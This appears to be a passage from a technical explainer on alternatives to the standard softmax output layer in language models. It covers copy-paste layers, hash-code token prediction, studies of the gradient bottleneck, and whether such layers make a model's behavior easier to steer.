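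Both functions always increase, so they never change the order of the logits, which seriously limits their use for controlling behavior. With the same W, an unargmaxable token stays unargmaxable, and "king" and "woman" still cannot be the two most likely words. In the three-token model, the logit for "warm" is always between the other two, so no increasing function can make "warm" the least likely word. Such a function can change only how far apart the probabilities are, though it does give training more freedom in arranging W. When Ganea and colleagues fitted 100,000 artificial distributions without a backbone, the learned function usually identified the most likely token more often than either the ordinary softmax or the mixture.

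### Copying tokens from the text

About 60% of the tokens in a typical collection of web text already appear earlier in the same passage. The copy-paste language models of Godey and Artzi use this by adding a second output layer that points at earlier positions in the text. It compares the current hidden state with the hidden state at each earlier position, much as attention does, and gives each position a weight. A token's copy probability is the total weight of the positions where it appears, and the final prediction is

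p(v) = (1 − λ) p_W(v) + λ p_copy(v)

where p_W is the ordinary prediction. The model sets λ in two steps. An extra entry in the vocabulary, which the model never writes, gets a probability c that serves as the signal to copy. The copying layer can then hand a share s of the decision back if it finds nothing suitable, so λ = c(1 − s).

This layer does not score tokens with W, so W's relations do not constrain it. The jester's text mentions both the woman and the king, so the copying layer could give "woman" and "king" 45% each, whatever their vectors in W. It could also make an unargmaxable token the most likely if that token has already appeared in the text. It cannot help with tokens that are new to the text, such as the opening word of a refusal.

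Godey and Artzi trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, the copying layer added about 3% to the computation, and models with it reached the final loss of ordinary models 1.25 times as fast with full attention and twice as fast when attention covered only the last 256 tokens. The layer raised average scores on standard benchmarks by 0.4 to 0.9 points. After fine-tuning on instructions, it raised the average over tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following from 24.2 to 26.4 with full attention and from 18.9 to 24.0 with the short window.

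### Spelling tokens with codes

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces the rows of W with codes. In the main version, each token has a fixed, essentially random code of four numbers between 0 and 16,383. The output layer predicts the four numbers one at a time, using a separate matrix for each and updating the hidden state between predictions. A token's probability is proportional to the product of the probabilities of its four numbers, and the software excludes codes that belong to no token.

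With four numbers per code, the log-probabilities can have rank up to about 4d, if each number has at least that many possible values. But the three updated hidden states are all determined by the first, so the model still has only d numbers to vary.

At 3 billion parameters, the model with codes scored 37.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, compared with 28.6% for the model with an ordinary output layer. It also scored higher on the other nine tests. The ordinary model may be a weak baseline, since it scored below the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model on LAMBADA (30.4%). Each result comes from a single training run, and the models with codes had twice as many parameters in their token tables. A 1-billion-parameter model with codes still reached 35.8% when its tables were the same size as the ordinary model's. At 100 million parameters, the codes brought no consistent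 gain.

Xue and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the higher rank, but one of their comparisons suggests otherwise. In a shorter set of training runs, they varied how many values each number could take. By their formula, going from 4,096 to 8,192 values doubles the rank limit, but going to 16,384 leaves it unchanged. Accuracy on LAMBADA was 30.3%, 30.5% and 30.9%, so the larger gain came from the step that left the limit unchanged. The shared vectors may matter more, because a rare token's vectors are also trained on every token that shares a number with it.

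### What a more expressive layer does for the gradient

In their work on the gradient bottleneck, Godey and Artzi object that more expressive output layers, including mixtures and bent logits, still compress the gradient, because it must fit into the d numbers of h. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, however, the mixture's K small layers took 620 numbers as input while the ordinary softmax took 400, and this wider connection to the backbone could account for part of the mixture's advantage.

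Godey and Artzi designed the copying layer with this objection in mind. It chooses among at most a few thousand positions rather than a hundred thousand tokens, so less of its gradient is lost on the way to the backbone. When they blocked that gradient, most of the benefit disappeared. But blocking it also prevents the backbone from learning hidden states useful for copying, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

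The strength of the objection depends on how much harm the compression does. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) tests this separately, which the experiments on narrower output layers did not do. It keeps the full W for predictions and for W's own updates, and lowers only the rank of the gradient that goes back to the backbone. In a model with a width of 96, halving that rank raised the loss by 0.06 nats, while halving the rank of W raised it by 0.18. In a smaller model, the gradient accounted for 44% to 69% of the damage.

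These models had at most 2.3 million parameters, so the proportions may differ at realistic sizes. The test also removes gradient directions that normally reach the backbone, so it does not show that restoring the missing ones would help. Murugan tried several extra paths to carry the lost part of the gradient, but none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate. Murugan also added tokens that are never correct, enlarging the output layer from 256 to 4,096 tokens, and this did no harm.

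### Why the single linear layer has survived

All the models in the first section's table still use one matrix and a softmax, probably in part because the benefit of alternatives has shrunk. The mixture of softmaxes made its early gains in models with widths of a few hundred. In experiments with frozen backbones, limiting the output layer's rank noticeably harmed perplexity only when the rank was below about 1,000, and current models are much wider than that. Rank was also a poor predictor of perplexity, even in the small recurrent models where mixtures worked best.

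The extra computation has grown as vocabularies have grown. Developers with 2.6 times the computation per token available can instead use it for a larger backbone or more training, which improve predictions in every context, not just ambiguous ones. The copying layer avoids this problem because it adds little computation, but it is new, and its largest published test used a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

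### Whether these layers make control easier

No paper on these replacement layers tests whether they make a model's behavior easier to control. The nearest evidence is that copy-paste models scored 1 to 2 points higher on a test of instruction following after fine-tuning. The gain could simply reflect better models overall.

In theory, the effect could go either way. A mixture makes more distributions reachable, and its weights give developers something new to adjust. But it breaks the rule that adding a fixed vector to the hidden state multiplies the odds between two tokens by the same factor in every context. In the ordinary three-token model, adding 0.5 to h always multiplies the odds of "hot" against "cold" by 2.7. In the mixture with hidden states of −2.185 and 2.185, adding 0.5 to both multiplies them by only 1.2, because each softmax already gives its own word most of the probability.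 A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in their output layers, steer both equally far toward the same behavior, and compare the off-target changes.
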